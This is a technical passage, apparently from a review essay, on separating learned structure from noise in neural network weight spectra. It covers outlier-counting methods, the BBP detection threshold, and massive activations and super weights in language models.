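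The plot can also be used to check the baseline, because white noise should give a straight line through the origin. Ke and colleagues simulated a 1000×200 matrix with five real components and noise whose variance differed between columns, with a spread of about a third of the average. The points did not fit such a line. An extended version of BEMA, with a second parameter for the spread of the column variances, fitted well. It estimated the average variance at 1.02, against a true value of 1, and found all five components. The edge has no simple formula in this case, so the method simulates 500 noise matrices with the fitted parameters and takes a high percentile of their largest singular values as the edge. This version may suit weight matrices whose columns are unequally noisy.

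Physicists tend to fit the density curve instead. They first smooth the singular values by Gaussian broadening, which replaces each one with a small bell curve and averages the bell curves. The bell curve at s_k has a width of (s_{k+a} − s_{k−a})/2, usually with a = 15, so it is narrower where singular values are denser. They then fit the Marchenko–Pastur density to the smoothed curve by least squares to estimate σ.

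Broadening blurs the edge we want to locate. In a 512×512 noise matrix, the top 15 singular values lie within about 0.17 of the edge at 2, and the broadening acts on a similar scale. In a 4096×4096 matrix, they lie within about 0.04 of the edge.

The strict density has area 1, but the bulk has a smaller area when some of the singular values are outliers. A fit with σ as its only parameter therefore cannot match both the height and the width of the bulk.

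The modified fit of Thamm and colleagues, with its extra free parameter, avoids this compromise. For a square matrix whose smallest singular value is near 0, their curve has the area

(E / 2S)²

where E is the fitted upper edge and S is the fitted σ√n. With E = 2 and S = 1.05, the area is 0.91, so about 91% of the singular values belong to the bulk. Thamm and colleagues read the extra parameter in this way, as an estimate of the share of the spectrum that still follows the law. The fitted S is then no longer the scale of the noise, though. An edge at 2 implies noise of scale 1, and S is 5% higher only because it also has to lower the curve.

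Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, deal with this by fitting twice. They first let the upper edge and the height vary freely, which locates the two ends of the bulk. They then fit the strict law, with σ alone, to a histogram of the singular values between those ends. This is probably the best of the curve-fitting methods, because it neither forces outliers into the curve nor mixes up height with noise strength. (Nishikawa and colleagues describe this work as using BEMA, but its supplement describes Gaussian broadening.)

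### The margin for finite size

The largest singular value fluctuates on a scale of m^(−2/3) because of the shape of the bulk. Just inside the edge, the density falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge. The expected number of singular values within a small distance d of the edge is therefore proportional to m·d^(3/2), which is about one when d is of order m^(−2/3).

The Tracy–Widom distribution describes these fluctuations. In standard units it has a mean of about −1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, which puts the largest noise value slightly inside the edge on average. But in about one noise matrix in six it lies outside, so counting from the bare edge produces too many false outliers. Ke and colleagues therefore raise the edge. In units of σ²n, their corrected squared edge is

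(1+√q)² + t·n^(−2/3)·q^(−1/6)·(1+√q)^(4/3)

where t is a percentile of the Tracy–Widom distribution. They recommend the 90th percentile, t ≈ 0.45, which allows a 10% chance of a false outlier in each matrix.

For a 4096×4096 matrix, this correction adds about 0.004 to a squared edge of 4. A 1% error in σ moves the squared edge by about 0.08, or 18 times as much, so the choice of percentile has little effect on the edge's position by comparison. It does affect the number of false outliers. LLaMA-2-7B has 128 attention matrices, so a 10% false-positive rate would give about 13 of them a false outlier even if all were pure noise. Using the 99th percentile (t ≈ 2.02) reduces this to about one and still adds only 0.02 to the squared edge.

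Effort is therefore better spent on estimating σ. In a 4096×4096 matrix, about 5 noise singular values land beyond the estimated edge if the estimate of σ is 1% too low, about 55 if it is 5% too low, and about 150 if it is 10% too low.

The same imbalance appears in one of Ke and colleagues' simulations, a 1000×500 matrix with ten real components and a noise variance of 2. BEMA estimated the variance at 2.04, probably because the ten large values shifted the ranks of all the others. This error raised the squared edge by about 0.12, compared with about 0.02 for the Tracy–Widom correction. BEMA still counted exactly ten components, because all ten were well above the edge. Looking for a sudden drop in the sorted values, a common shortcut, was less helpful because different drops suggested 6, 7, 10 or 11 components.

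Ke and colleagues also construct a confidence interval for the number of components by counting them once with a strict percentile and once with a lenient one. The interval accounts for random variation in the largest noise value but not for the possibility that the noise model is wrong, which is the larger worry for a trained weight matrix.

### How much the choice of method matters

Nishikawa and colleagues compared BEMA with a one-parameter fit after Gaussian broadening. They trained a fully connected network (MLP), an enlarged LeNet and an AlexNet on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They chose network types for which Thamm and colleagues had rejected heavy tails, so a Marchenko–Pastur bulk was at least plausible. The table gives the number of singular values beyond the edge.

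| Layer | MNIST, BEMA | MNIST, broadening | CIFAR-10, BEMA | CIFAR-10, broadening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, fully connected 1 | 51 | 47 | 226 | 260 |
| MLP, fully connected 2 | 20 | 17 | 95 | 112 |
| MLP, fully connected 3 | 10 | 10 | 61 | 61 |
| LeNet, convolutional 2 | 28 | 28 | 51 | 54 |
| LeNet, fully connected 1 | 53 | 53 | 138 | 117 |
| AlexNet, convolutional 2 | 35 | 33 | 59 | 61 |
| AlexNet, convolutional 3 | 42 | 39 | 85 | 89 |
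| AlexNet, convolutional 4 | 54 | 50 | 84 | 81 |
| AlexNet, convolutional 5 | 47 | 43 | 49 | 44 |
| AlexNet, fully connected 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AlexNet, fully connected 2 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

On MNIST, the two methods' counts never differ by more than four. On CIFAR-10, where more singular values lie beyond the edge and the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits less well, they differ by up to 34, and neither method consistently gives the higher count.

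The largest disagreement occurs where BEMA's assumptions fail. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 MLP has 1024 singular values, and BEMA excludes the top 205 from its fit. It then finds 226 outliers, so it used about 20 outliers to estimate the noise. The same happens in LeNet's fully connected layer, where BEMA excludes the top 100 of 500 singular values and finds 138 outliers. When there are more outliers than excluded values, the obvious remedy is to exclude more of the top values and fit again.

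The choice of method made almost no difference to accuracy. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed everything below the edge from all layers of the LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, the network scored 76.3% with either method. They also scored each threshold by how well the singular vectors it keeps should match those of the learned matrix. When they used the better-scoring method for each layer, accuracy was 76.4%.

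The scores were also nearly equal, at 0.969 with 226 outliers and 0.971 with 260 for the MLP layer. This is partly because the score weights each outlier by its distance above the edge, so the borderline singular values on which the two methods disagree contribute little. The accuracy result is more informative, and it suggests that a few dozen borderline values do not matter much in a network like this one.

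Singular values below the edge can still contribute to accuracy. Removing all the singular values inside the fitted bulk of an MLP trained on MNIST lowered its accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%. The network may therefore need the bulk even when two methods agree closely on where it ends.

### Running the procedure on pure noise

Any method for finding outliers should find almost none in a matrix of pure noise. Testing this takes little compute, and the outlier counts that Dewage and colleagues report for eleven transformers show why the test is worth running.

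They estimate the noise from the median, with a formula instead of the exact constant:

σ̂² = median(s²) / (1+γ)

where γ = 1/q is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. Their σ̂² is on a different scale from the σ² used so far, and on that scale the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the squared edge at σ̂²(1+√γ)². (Another common form of the edge has 1/√γ in place of √γ. It gives the same result for a square matrix, but for a 4096×1024 matrix it would flag more than half of the singular values, and Dewage and colleagues report at most a third.)

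The formula treats the median of s² as 1+q, in units of σ²n. That value is the midpoint between the two squared edges, and the true median is lower because the squared singular values of noise are concentrated near the lower edge. For a square matrix, the true median is 0.65, while the formula uses 2. The resulting estimate of σ is 43% too low, which puts the upper edge of the singular values at 1.14σ√n instead of 2σ√n, well inside the bulk.

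About 31% of the singular values of a pure-noise square matrix lie above 1.14. For a 4096×1024 matrix, the estimate of σ is 14% too low and the rule flags about 13% of the noise. The next table compares the reported averages per layer with the same rule's results for white noise of the same shape. The noise figures come from applying the rule to the Marchenko–Pastur law and do not appear in the paper. The table's percentages are the flagged values' share of the sum of squared singular values.

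| Matrices | Shape | Flagged in pure noise | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, query and key | 4096×4096 | 1,288 (72%) | 1,509–1,519 (88–89%) |
| LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, value and output | 4096×4096 | 1,288 (72%) | 1,391–1,398 (79–80%) |
| BERT-base, all four | 768×768 | 241 (72%) | 261–276 (80–87%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, key | 4096×1024 | 138 (25%) | 341 (75%) |
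| LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, value | 4096×1024 | 138 (25%) | 212–219 (43–44%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, value | 3584×512 | 46 (15%) | 73 (26%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, value | 1536×256 | 26 (18%) | 27 (18%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 896×128 | 11 (15%) | 13 (16%) |

For the LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 matrices, pure noise would produce 85% to 93% as many "outliers" as the trained weights do. The value matrices in the two smallest Qwen models are close to the noise prediction on both measures.

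The LLaMA spectra still depart from the law expected for noise. Their flagged values hold a clearly larger share of the sum of squares than noise would, especially in the query and key matrices. But the number of flagged values is not the number of outliers, and subtracting the number expected from noise does not correct it, because learned structure also changes the median. With the exact constant, the edge for a square matrix would move from 1.41 to 2.48 times the median singular value. How many values would remain beyond that edge cannot be calculated from the published averages.

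The estimator of σ that Dewage and colleagues use is approximate, and its error is largest for square matrices, the most ordinary shape in their sample. The error shrinks as a matrix gets longer, and at 3584×512 the estimate is only about 9% too low. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that the exact median differs slightly from their formula, but they point to matrices with unusual aspect ratios as the ones where this could matter.

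The noise check also weakens one of their comparisons between models. They find far fewer outliers in the value matrices of models whose query heads share keys and values, and suggest that these matrices store learned information more diffusely. The average count falls from 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B to 219 in LLaMA-3-8B, a factor of about six. But for pure noise, the change in matrix shape alone would reduce the count from 1,288 to 138, a factor of about nine, so the fall is not evidence that the value matrices store information differently.

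Their removal experiments on square matrices, likewise, compare roughly the top third of each spectrum with the rest, rather than outliers with bulk.

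## When a learned component becomes visible, and when it cannot

Even with a fair baseline and an exact value of σ, some learned components are not visible in the spectrum. In the signal-plus-noise model, when a spike is below the detection threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk and the top singular vectors carry no information about the spike.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, described this effect precisely for one type of Gaussian data. The threshold is usually called BBP, after their initials. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the version that applies to weight matrices, which covers the singular values and vectors of rectangular matrices.

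### The detection threshold

Let W be white noise plus a single spike θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the strength of the spike in units of σ√n. As the matrix grows with m/n fixed at q, its largest singular value converges to

√[(θ²+1)(θ²+q)] / θ if θ > q^(1/4)

1 + √q otherwise

The squared overlap between an observed singular vector and the true one is the square of their dot product. It is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Above the threshold, it converges to

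1 − q(1+θ²) / [θ²(θ²+q)] for the right singular vector

1 − (θ²+q) / [θ²(θ²+1)] for the left singular vector

Below the threshold, both overlaps converge to 0. (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi put the shorter side of the matrix first, so their left singular vector is the right one here.)

For a square matrix, the threshold is 1, the outlier is at θ + 1/θ, and both squared overlaps are 1 − 1/θ². The table compares this case with a 4096×1024 matrix, which has a threshold of 0.71 and an edge at 1.5.

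| Spike θ | Square: outlier | Square: squared overlap | 4096×1024: outlier | 4096×1024: right overlap | 4096×1024: left overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none | 0 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 3.21 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Noise inflates the observed singular value, so estimating a spike's strength means correcting it downward.

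Whether a learned component is visible depends on the shape of the matrix. If LLaMA-3's query and key matrices have the same σ, a learned component of strength 0.9 is invisible in the square query matrix but produces an outlier in the narrower key matrix. Two matrices can therefore have different numbers of outliers even if their learned components are equally strong.

The formulas describe infinitely large matrices, but they are accurate at modest sizes. Nishikawa and colleagues added spikes of strength 3 and 2 to noise with q = 0.5 and averaged the results over 100 draws. At 200×100, the squared overlaps were 0.940 and 0.859, and the limits for the right singular vectors are 0.942 and 0.861. (Their text assigns the formula to the vectors on the longer side, for which the limits would be only 0.89 and 0.78.)

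If there are only a few spikes, each one follows the same formulas separately. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) shows that very many equal spikes raise the threshold.

In the model that Baik and colleagues studied, the noise has ℓ times as much variance along one direction as along the others, and nothing is added to it, much as in the learned-covariance baseline of Guth and colleagues. The threshold and the outlier's position are the same as above if ℓ = 1 + θ². With Gaussian noise, this is because a spike changes only what W does to v. The noise alone maps v to a random vector of length about 1. Adding θu lengthens that vector to about √(1+θ²), and stronger noise along v would have the same effect. We therefore cannot tell from the spectrum whether training added a component to the noise or amplified the noise along one direction.

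Both cases strengthen W along v, so neither can produce an outlier below the bulk. The small outliers that Staats and colleagues found in key and value matrices need another explanation, such as learning that weakens W along certain input directions.

### Why there is a threshold

Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came from the details of the computation and that they had no intuitive reason for it. A square matrix illustrates part of the reason. W stretches v to a length of √(1+θ²), because the noise contributes a length of 1 and the spike adds θ at nearly a right angle. For θ = 1.5, this length is 1.80, which is less than the 2 that the noise reaches along its own top direction. The outlier is still at 2.17, because the top singular vector tilts away from v toward directions that the noise stretches strongly. W stretches this combined direction more than it stretches v,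 and more than the noise alone stretches any direction. For θ = 0.9, W stretches no combination to a length above 2.

The proof makes this exact. For a value z beyond the edge, let A(z) be the average of z/(z²−s²) over the singular values s of the noise. Singular values close to z count most, so A(z) measures how much the noise can reinforce a component at that level. For a large square matrix, z is a singular value of W when

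θ · A(z) = 1, with A(z) = [z − √(z²−4)] / 2

As z rises from the edge, A(z) falls from 1 toward 0, so the equation has one solution, z = θ + 1/θ, if θ is above 1 and none if θ is below 1. For a rectangular matrix, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use the product of two such averages, one for each side of the matrix. This product is at most 1/√q, so the threshold for θ is q^(1/4).

A(z) stays finite at the edge only because the noise has so few singular values there. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the threshold disappears if the density of singular values does not fall to zero at the edge. Some networks start from a random orthogonal matrix, an extreme case in which all singular values are 1. Any spike, however weak, then produces two outliers, one above 1 and one below. A spike of strength 0.1 puts them at 1.05 and 0.95, and the top singular vectors have a squared overlap with the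 spike of slightly more than one half. The same spike would be invisible in Gaussian noise of the same overall size. Randomness from training would soon spread out the orthogonal matrix's singular values and restore a threshold, so the threshold is probably absent only during the early steps.

The shape of the edge also determines how the overlap grows. With white noise, the overlap rises smoothly from 0 at the threshold. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026) show in *Discontinuous BBP transitions* that it jumps to a positive value if the density vanishes faster than linearly at the edge. One of their examples corresponds to a matrix whose rows have unequal noise levels, with very few rows near the maximum. In finite matrices of this kind, a spike well below the theoretical threshold can produce an outlier, although the result varies strongly between draws. Uneven noise can therefore change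 which real components are visible, as well as create false outliers.

### Spikes just above the threshold

A spike slightly above the threshold barely moves the largest singular value. In a square matrix, the distance from the edge to the outlier is (θ−1)²/θ. At θ = 1.1, this distance is 0.009, about half a percent of the edge value.

Small errors in σ can therefore hide fairly strong spikes. If the estimate of σ is 1% too high, the estimated edge of a square matrix is at 2.02, and spikes with strengths up to 1.15 stay below it. That limit rises to 1.37 if the estimate is 5% too high and to 1.56 if it is 10% too high. The margin for finite size has a much smaller effect. At the 99th percentile, it hides spikes only up to a strength of about 1.07 in a 4096×4096 matrix.

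An outlier close to the edge also has unreliable singular vectors. In a square matrix, an observed value of 2.05 implies a spike of strength 1.25 and a squared overlap of 0.36, so although the outlier is real, its singular vector is mostly noise. Using that vector to identify a learned feature, for example by listing the inputs that align with it, could easily mislead.

### Why a component below the threshold can still matter

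A spike below the threshold is tiny by the usual measures of size. In a 4096×4096 matrix, its squared norm is less than 1, while the noise has a squared norm of 4096.

Whether a spike matters to the network depends on the inputs. An input of length 1 in a random direction typically has a component of about 1/64 along v, the spike's input direction. A spike of strength 0.9 then adds a vector of length about 0.014 to the output, and the noise adds one of length about 1, so the spike makes almost no difference.

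If the input points along v, the spike contributes a length of 0.9 to the output. The noise contributes a length of 1, but this is spread over 4096 output directions, so only about 1/64 of it lies along u. A later layer that reads the output along u therefore receives 0.9 from the spike and about 0.016 from the noise, a ratio of 58 to 1. Even if only 1% of the input's squared length lies along v, the ratio is almost 6 to 1.

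This arithmetic shows that a network could use a component that its spectrum does not reveal. Only experiments on trained networks can show how often this happens.

Such a spike can be found when candidate directions are available. uᵀWv equals 0.9 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/64, so anyone who knows u and v can detect the spike at 58 standard deviations. Finding the spike is hard when the directions are unknown and only the matrix is available. Data on a layer's inputs can suggest candidates for v, but an analysis of the weights alone doesn't use that data.

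### What "undetectable" can mean

The BBP threshold limits one method, looking for an outlier and reading off its singular vectors. Another method may still find a spike that this one misses. In other cases, no method can find the spike, or the only methods that can are far too slow to run.

Other tests can find some spikes that the top singular value misses, and sparse spikes are the clearest example. Suppose a spike of strength 0.9 in 4096×4096 Gaussian noise is spread equally over just 8 rows and 8 columns. The top singular value does not reveal it, because Gaussian noise has no preferred directions, so the threshold is the same for every u and v. But the spike adds 7.2σ to each of 64 weights, while the largest of the 16.8 million noise weights is typically only about 5.5σ. A list of the largest weights would therefore be enough to find the spike.

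Now let the spike involve 100 rows and 100 columns, with a random sign for each. It changes each of 10,000 weights by 0.58σ, which is too little to notice in any single weight. An exhaustive search could still find it:

1. Choose 100 rows and 100 columns, and give each a sign.
2. Multiply each of the 10,000 weights where they cross by the signs of its row and column.
3. Add up the results, divide by 100, and repeat for every possible choice.

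The correct choice scores about 58σ, while the best score in pure noise is at most about 46σ. But there are more than 10⁴⁶⁰ choices, so nobody could check them all. A faster method may exist for matrices of this size. For very large matrices, with blocks much wider than √n, theorists know of no fast method that works reliably below the threshold, and they have evidence that none exists.

Mathematicians have proved that no test, even with unlimited computing time, can reliably distinguish a matrix with a spike below the threshold from pure Gaussian noise if u and v can point in any direction, with no sparsity to exploit. Some tests do slightly better than guessing, but their error rate does not go to zero as the matrix grows.

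This result depends on the noise being Gaussian. One common form of Glorot initialization draws the weights from a uniform distribution, so every weight lies within 1.73σ of zero. An evenly spread spike of strength 0.9 would push about 68,000 of the 16.8 million weights past those limits, and their positions and signs would reveal u and v. Further training would quickly blur these sharp limits.

Cryptographic work has shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant structure in a network's weights so that no efficient test finds it.

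### How components cross the threshold in training

A learned component starts with no strength at all, so it has to cross the threshold during training if it is ever to become visible. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve a simple case exactly. A linear "student" matrix starts as Gaussian noise with σ√n = c and learns to copy a "teacher" matrix made of a single component of strength 1. With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, one step of gradient descent with step size ε gives

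W_new = (1−ε)·W + ε·W_teacher

This step adds a spike of strength ε and shrinks the noise to (1−ε)c. The spike becomes visible if ε/[(1−ε)c] exceeds q^(1/4), so for q = 0.5 and c = 1, a single step must be larger than about 0.46. In simulations with 200×100 matrices, the largest singular value followed the edge up to this step size and then followed the predicted position of the outlier.

With smaller steps, the spike needs more time. After t steps, its strength is 1 − (1−ε)^t and the noise has shrunk to (1−ε)^t·c, so the outlier appears at

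t = ln(1 + q^(1/4)·c) / [−ln(1−ε)]

For the same q and c, the outlier appears at the 6th step if ε = 0.1 and at the 61st if ε = 0.01. By then, the student has learned about 46% of the teacher's component, and its loss has fallen by about 70%. An outlier is therefore a rather late sign of learning in this model.

When data are limited, the sample distorts both the noise and the spike. Park and colleagues find that with only as many examples as input dimensions, the outlier exists only within a narrow range of step sizes. Beyond that range, the bulk widens and absorbs the outlier again.

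For nonlinear networks, the derivation of the critical step size is approximate and covers only the first update, so simulations are used for the rest of training. After 75 steps, the boundaries calculated for the first step were still a useful guide to whether the top singular vector aligned with the teacher.

Real tasks have no known teacher to compare with, so Park and colleagues compare the top singular vectors of networks trained from different random seeds. Vectors made of noise would differ from run to run, while learned ones should agree. This is a useful check on an outlier, but it only works if the runs share the same coordinates. The neurons of a hidden layer can end up in a different order in each run, so they have to be aligned first.

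In the solvable model, the teacher's component is independent of the initial noise, but in a deep network the learned component generally depends on it, because the network uses its current weights to compute the vectors of inputs and error signals that make up each update. This dependence can change the threshold. In an extreme case, training might strengthen the top singular component of the noise by θ. The largest singular value of a square matrix would then move from 2 to 2 + θ for any positive θ, so there would be no threshold.

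In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) derive a condition for outliers that allows for this dependence. The condition uses the overlaps between the vectors that make up the updates, and "response functions", which measure how those vectors would change if the signals passing through the initial weights changed slightly. The bulk keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape, and the outliers lie where the determinant of a matrix built from these quantities is zero. The derivation uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces a huge number of interacting neurons with one typical neuron in random surroundings. Its predictions closely matched simulations of a nonlinear network with three hidden layers and of smaller linear models, though the derivation is not a rigorous proof.

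In their linear networks, one outlier emerges for each output. This may explain why Nishikawa and colleagues found only 10 or 11 outliers in each of AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, since both of their tasks have ten classes.

Lauditi and colleagues also trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, using μP, a way of scaling initial weights and learning rates that keeps training similar across widths. A few outliers separated from a stable bulk over thousands of steps, and networks of width 256 behaved much like those of width 2048. In their linear networks, the first outlier appeared at a much more consistent time across widths with μP than with the main alternative. The step at which an outlier appears can therefore depend on these scaling choices as well as on the task.

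The same picture of a fixed bulk plus a few spikes failed on larger tasks. In a network trained on ImageNet, the bulk shifted toward smaller values and grew a tail past the edge. The change was more pronounced in GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the number of outputs causes this. One of their language models has a width of 768 but about 50,000 possible output tokens, so what it learns can involve as many components as its matrices can hold. Their explanation is tentative because they derive it only for a linear network after a single gradient step. Still, the spectra are a good reason not to expect a fixed bulk plus a few spikes in a language model.

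### Why the threshold matters less for parameter updates

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, argues that the BBP threshold is "vacuous" for matrices of parameter updates, which are very different from weight matrices. Each row of Xu's matrix is one of ten successive updates to all of a model's parameters, so the matrix has 10 rows and about 163 million columns. For this shape, q is about 6×10⁻⁸ and the bulk runs only from 0.99975 to 1.00025. The threshold is about 0.016, so even a faint direction shared by the ten updates would produce an outlier. Xu therefore studies the gaps between the ten singular values, and reports that these gaps changed before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay.

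The argument from the shape of the matrix is sound, but Xu's measurements do not show that all ten singular values are signal. Xu compares the observed singular values with the threshold for the strength of a spike, but they should be compared with the edge of the bulk. Pure noise of this shape has singular values close to 1, about 65 times the threshold. Xu concludes that the smallest singular value is far above the noise because its median ratios to the threshold are 53 and 56 in two language models, but both are lower than the ratio for pure noise.

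The spread of the singular values is better evidence. In white noise, all ten would agree to within about 0.05%, but the largest ratio between neighbouring values averaged 1.73 in one model and 2.17 in the other, so the updates are not independent white noise. Momentum, which AdamW uses to carry some of each update into the next, could be part of the reason.

For weight matrices with q between 1/4 and 1, the threshold is between 0.71 and 1, close to the amount by which noise stretches a typical input. A component can therefore be strong enough to be useful but too weak to produce an outlier. Xu also notes that the threshold can matter again when the analysis covers single layers instead of the whole model.

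## Reading the large outliers of language models

A singular value well beyond a correctly placed edge shows that a matrix has structure that white noise lacks, but not what that structure means, if anything. Some of the largest outliers in language models come from simple features of the weights, such as an average slightly different from zero. Others come from a few coordinates of the residual stream whose values are thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers need to rule out both causes before they can count an outlier as a direction the layer has learned.

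### Means, single weights and loud rows

A component produces an outlier once its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds the detection threshold σ(nm)^(1/4). For a 4096×4096 matrix, this threshold is 64σ, whether the component is spread over all 16.8 million weights or confined to one.

If the entries have a nonzero mean μ, the constant part of the matrix has norm 4096μ, which exceeds 64σ once μ exceeds σ/64. A mean of σ/10 puts an outlier at about 6.6, more than three times the edge, although the mean contributes only 1% of the sum of squares and would be hard to notice in a histogram of the entries. The outlier's two singular vectors are nearly constant. Such an offset can arise without the layer learning anything interesting. For instance, if a layer's inputs are mostly positive, each update from a single example pushes most of a neuron's incoming weights in the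 same direction.

A single weight produces an outlier once it exceeds about 64σ. At 128σ, the outlier is at 2.5, and both of its singular vectors have about three quarters of their squared length on one coordinate. In pure noise, the largest coordinate of a singular vector typically holds about 0.3% of the squared length.

A single row produces an outlier when its entries have more than √2 times the usual standard deviation, which makes its norm at least about 41% larger than that of the other rows. Row norms in white noise vary by only about 1%, so this never happens by chance, but a difference of 41% is modest for a trained network. The row with three times the usual standard deviation, which gave an outlier at 3.2, accounts for about 88% of the squared length of the left singular vector. The right singular vector resembles the row itself, so it is spread out and could easily be mistaken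 for a learned direction. When a column has unusually large entries, the right singular vector is concentrated on that column and the left one is spread out.

When several weights are large, their positions affect whether they produce an outlier. Four weights of 40σ in the same row form a component of norm 80σ and produce an outlier at 2.05. If the same four weights are in different rows and columns, they produce no outlier, because each is a separate component below the threshold.

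### Coordinates with extreme values

Since 2021, researchers have repeatedly found residual-stream coordinates with extreme values, and have given them several names.

Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) studied what they called outlier dimensions in BERT, an early transformer. BERT's normalization layers rescale the residual-stream vector, then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor and add a learned bias. Disabling the factors and biases for the same few coordinates in every layer severely damaged the model, although they made up less than 0.0001% of its parameters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) with first identifying extreme dimensions in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel called them rogue dimensions because one to three of them can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. Such dimensions can still distort comparisons between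 a model's internal vectors if each coordinate is not standardized first.

Later work separated coordinates that are large for most tokens from those that are enormous for only a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the second kind in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations occur at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median value is 0.2. Setting these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Fixing them at their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model depends on these activations but doesn't need them to vary with the text.

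Later work supports this result. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that after normalization the entire vector of such a token is almost constant, not just its extreme coordinates. When the researchers replaced this vector with a fixed one, the model performed as before.

Not all current models have massive activations. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) find none in OpenAI's GPT-OSS and no prominent ones in Qwen3-Next, where the largest value is 38.5. Both models still have coordinates that are large for nearly every token, which Qiu and colleagues call residual sinks and Dettmers and colleagues (2022) called outlier features. The two kinds of outlier overlap in some models. Sun and colleagues (2024) found ten outlier features in LLaMA-2-7B, none at the coordinates with massive activations, but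 in Qwen3-235B coordinate 1423 is both a residual sink and the site of a massive activation.

Yu and colleagues (2024) reported that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can ruin a language model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. I find this unconvincing, because those five models may have super weights that are not their largest weights. The experiment does show that size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

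A super weight need not be visible in the spectrum either. Most of the largest weights that Subramanian and colleagues found are in down-projection matrices. In LLaMA-2-7B these are 4096×11008, so a single weight must exceed about 82σ to produce an outlier. A weight of 50σ could be indispensable to the model without producing one.

### Why models develop them

Much of the explanation for these outliers involves attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. A token's attention weights over itself and earlier tokens must sum to 1, even when a head has no useful information to move between tokens. The head can avoid disrupting the output by putting the excess attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, usually the first token.

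Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how massive activations help to create these sinks in LLaMA-2-7B:

1. An early feedforward layer responds to one particular input direction, which the first token and some punctuation marks share. It roughly squares the input's component along that direction and multiplies it by abnormally large down-projection weights.
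2. The residual stream carries the resulting values through the middle layers, until a late layer adds nearly opposite values and cancels them.
3. In between, each normalization divides the vector by its length, which the huge coordinates dominate. Different tokens therefore become almost the same vector, with most of its length in a few coordinates.
4. The key matrix turns this constant vector into a nearly constant key, which the queries in many heads match.

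Chen and colleagues add that the value matrix maps the constant vector almost to zero, because the vector lies along right singular vectors with very small singular values. Here learning has weakened a matrix along an input direction, which might explain some of the small outliers that Staats and colleagues found in value matrices.

Normalization affects massive activations more than it affects attention sinks. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalization at the end of each block reduced it to 520, and a variant that also limited the input normalization to queries and keys reduced it to 92. Perplexity stayed about the same or improved slightly. The share of attention sinks barely changed, so sinks don't require massive activations.

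The optimizer is a more disputed cause. Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each weight's update separately, according to the recent size of its gradients. Rotating the residual stream would leave the network's behaviour unchanged but would alter these updates, so Adam can favour individual coordinates. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) blame prolonged training with AdamW, noting that extreme activations grow from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three image encoders, each trained more extensively than the last. But these encoders also differ in other ways, and when Sun and colleagues doubled the training tokens of their language model, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

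AdamW's settings affect how large the outliers get. Without weight decay, the largest activation in the same series reached 12,275. But AdamW alone is not enough to cause outliers. Qiu and colleagues kept Adam and added learned gates to the attention layers and after each normalization. In a 2-billion-parameter model, this reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss.

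Researchers disagree about whether models need the extreme values. Two groups replaced normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately, which removes most of these values. Sun and colleagues saw no loss of quality. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, training diverged at the usual learning rate, and at a much lower rate the loss was 2.216 instead of 1.964. Their usual rate was about 14 times that of Sun and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. Qiu and colleagues argue that an extreme coordinate increases the length by which normalization divides, and so shrinks all the other coordinates. Their gates do this rescaling explicitly, so the network probably needs the rescaling and not the extreme values.

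### From an extreme coordinate to an outlier

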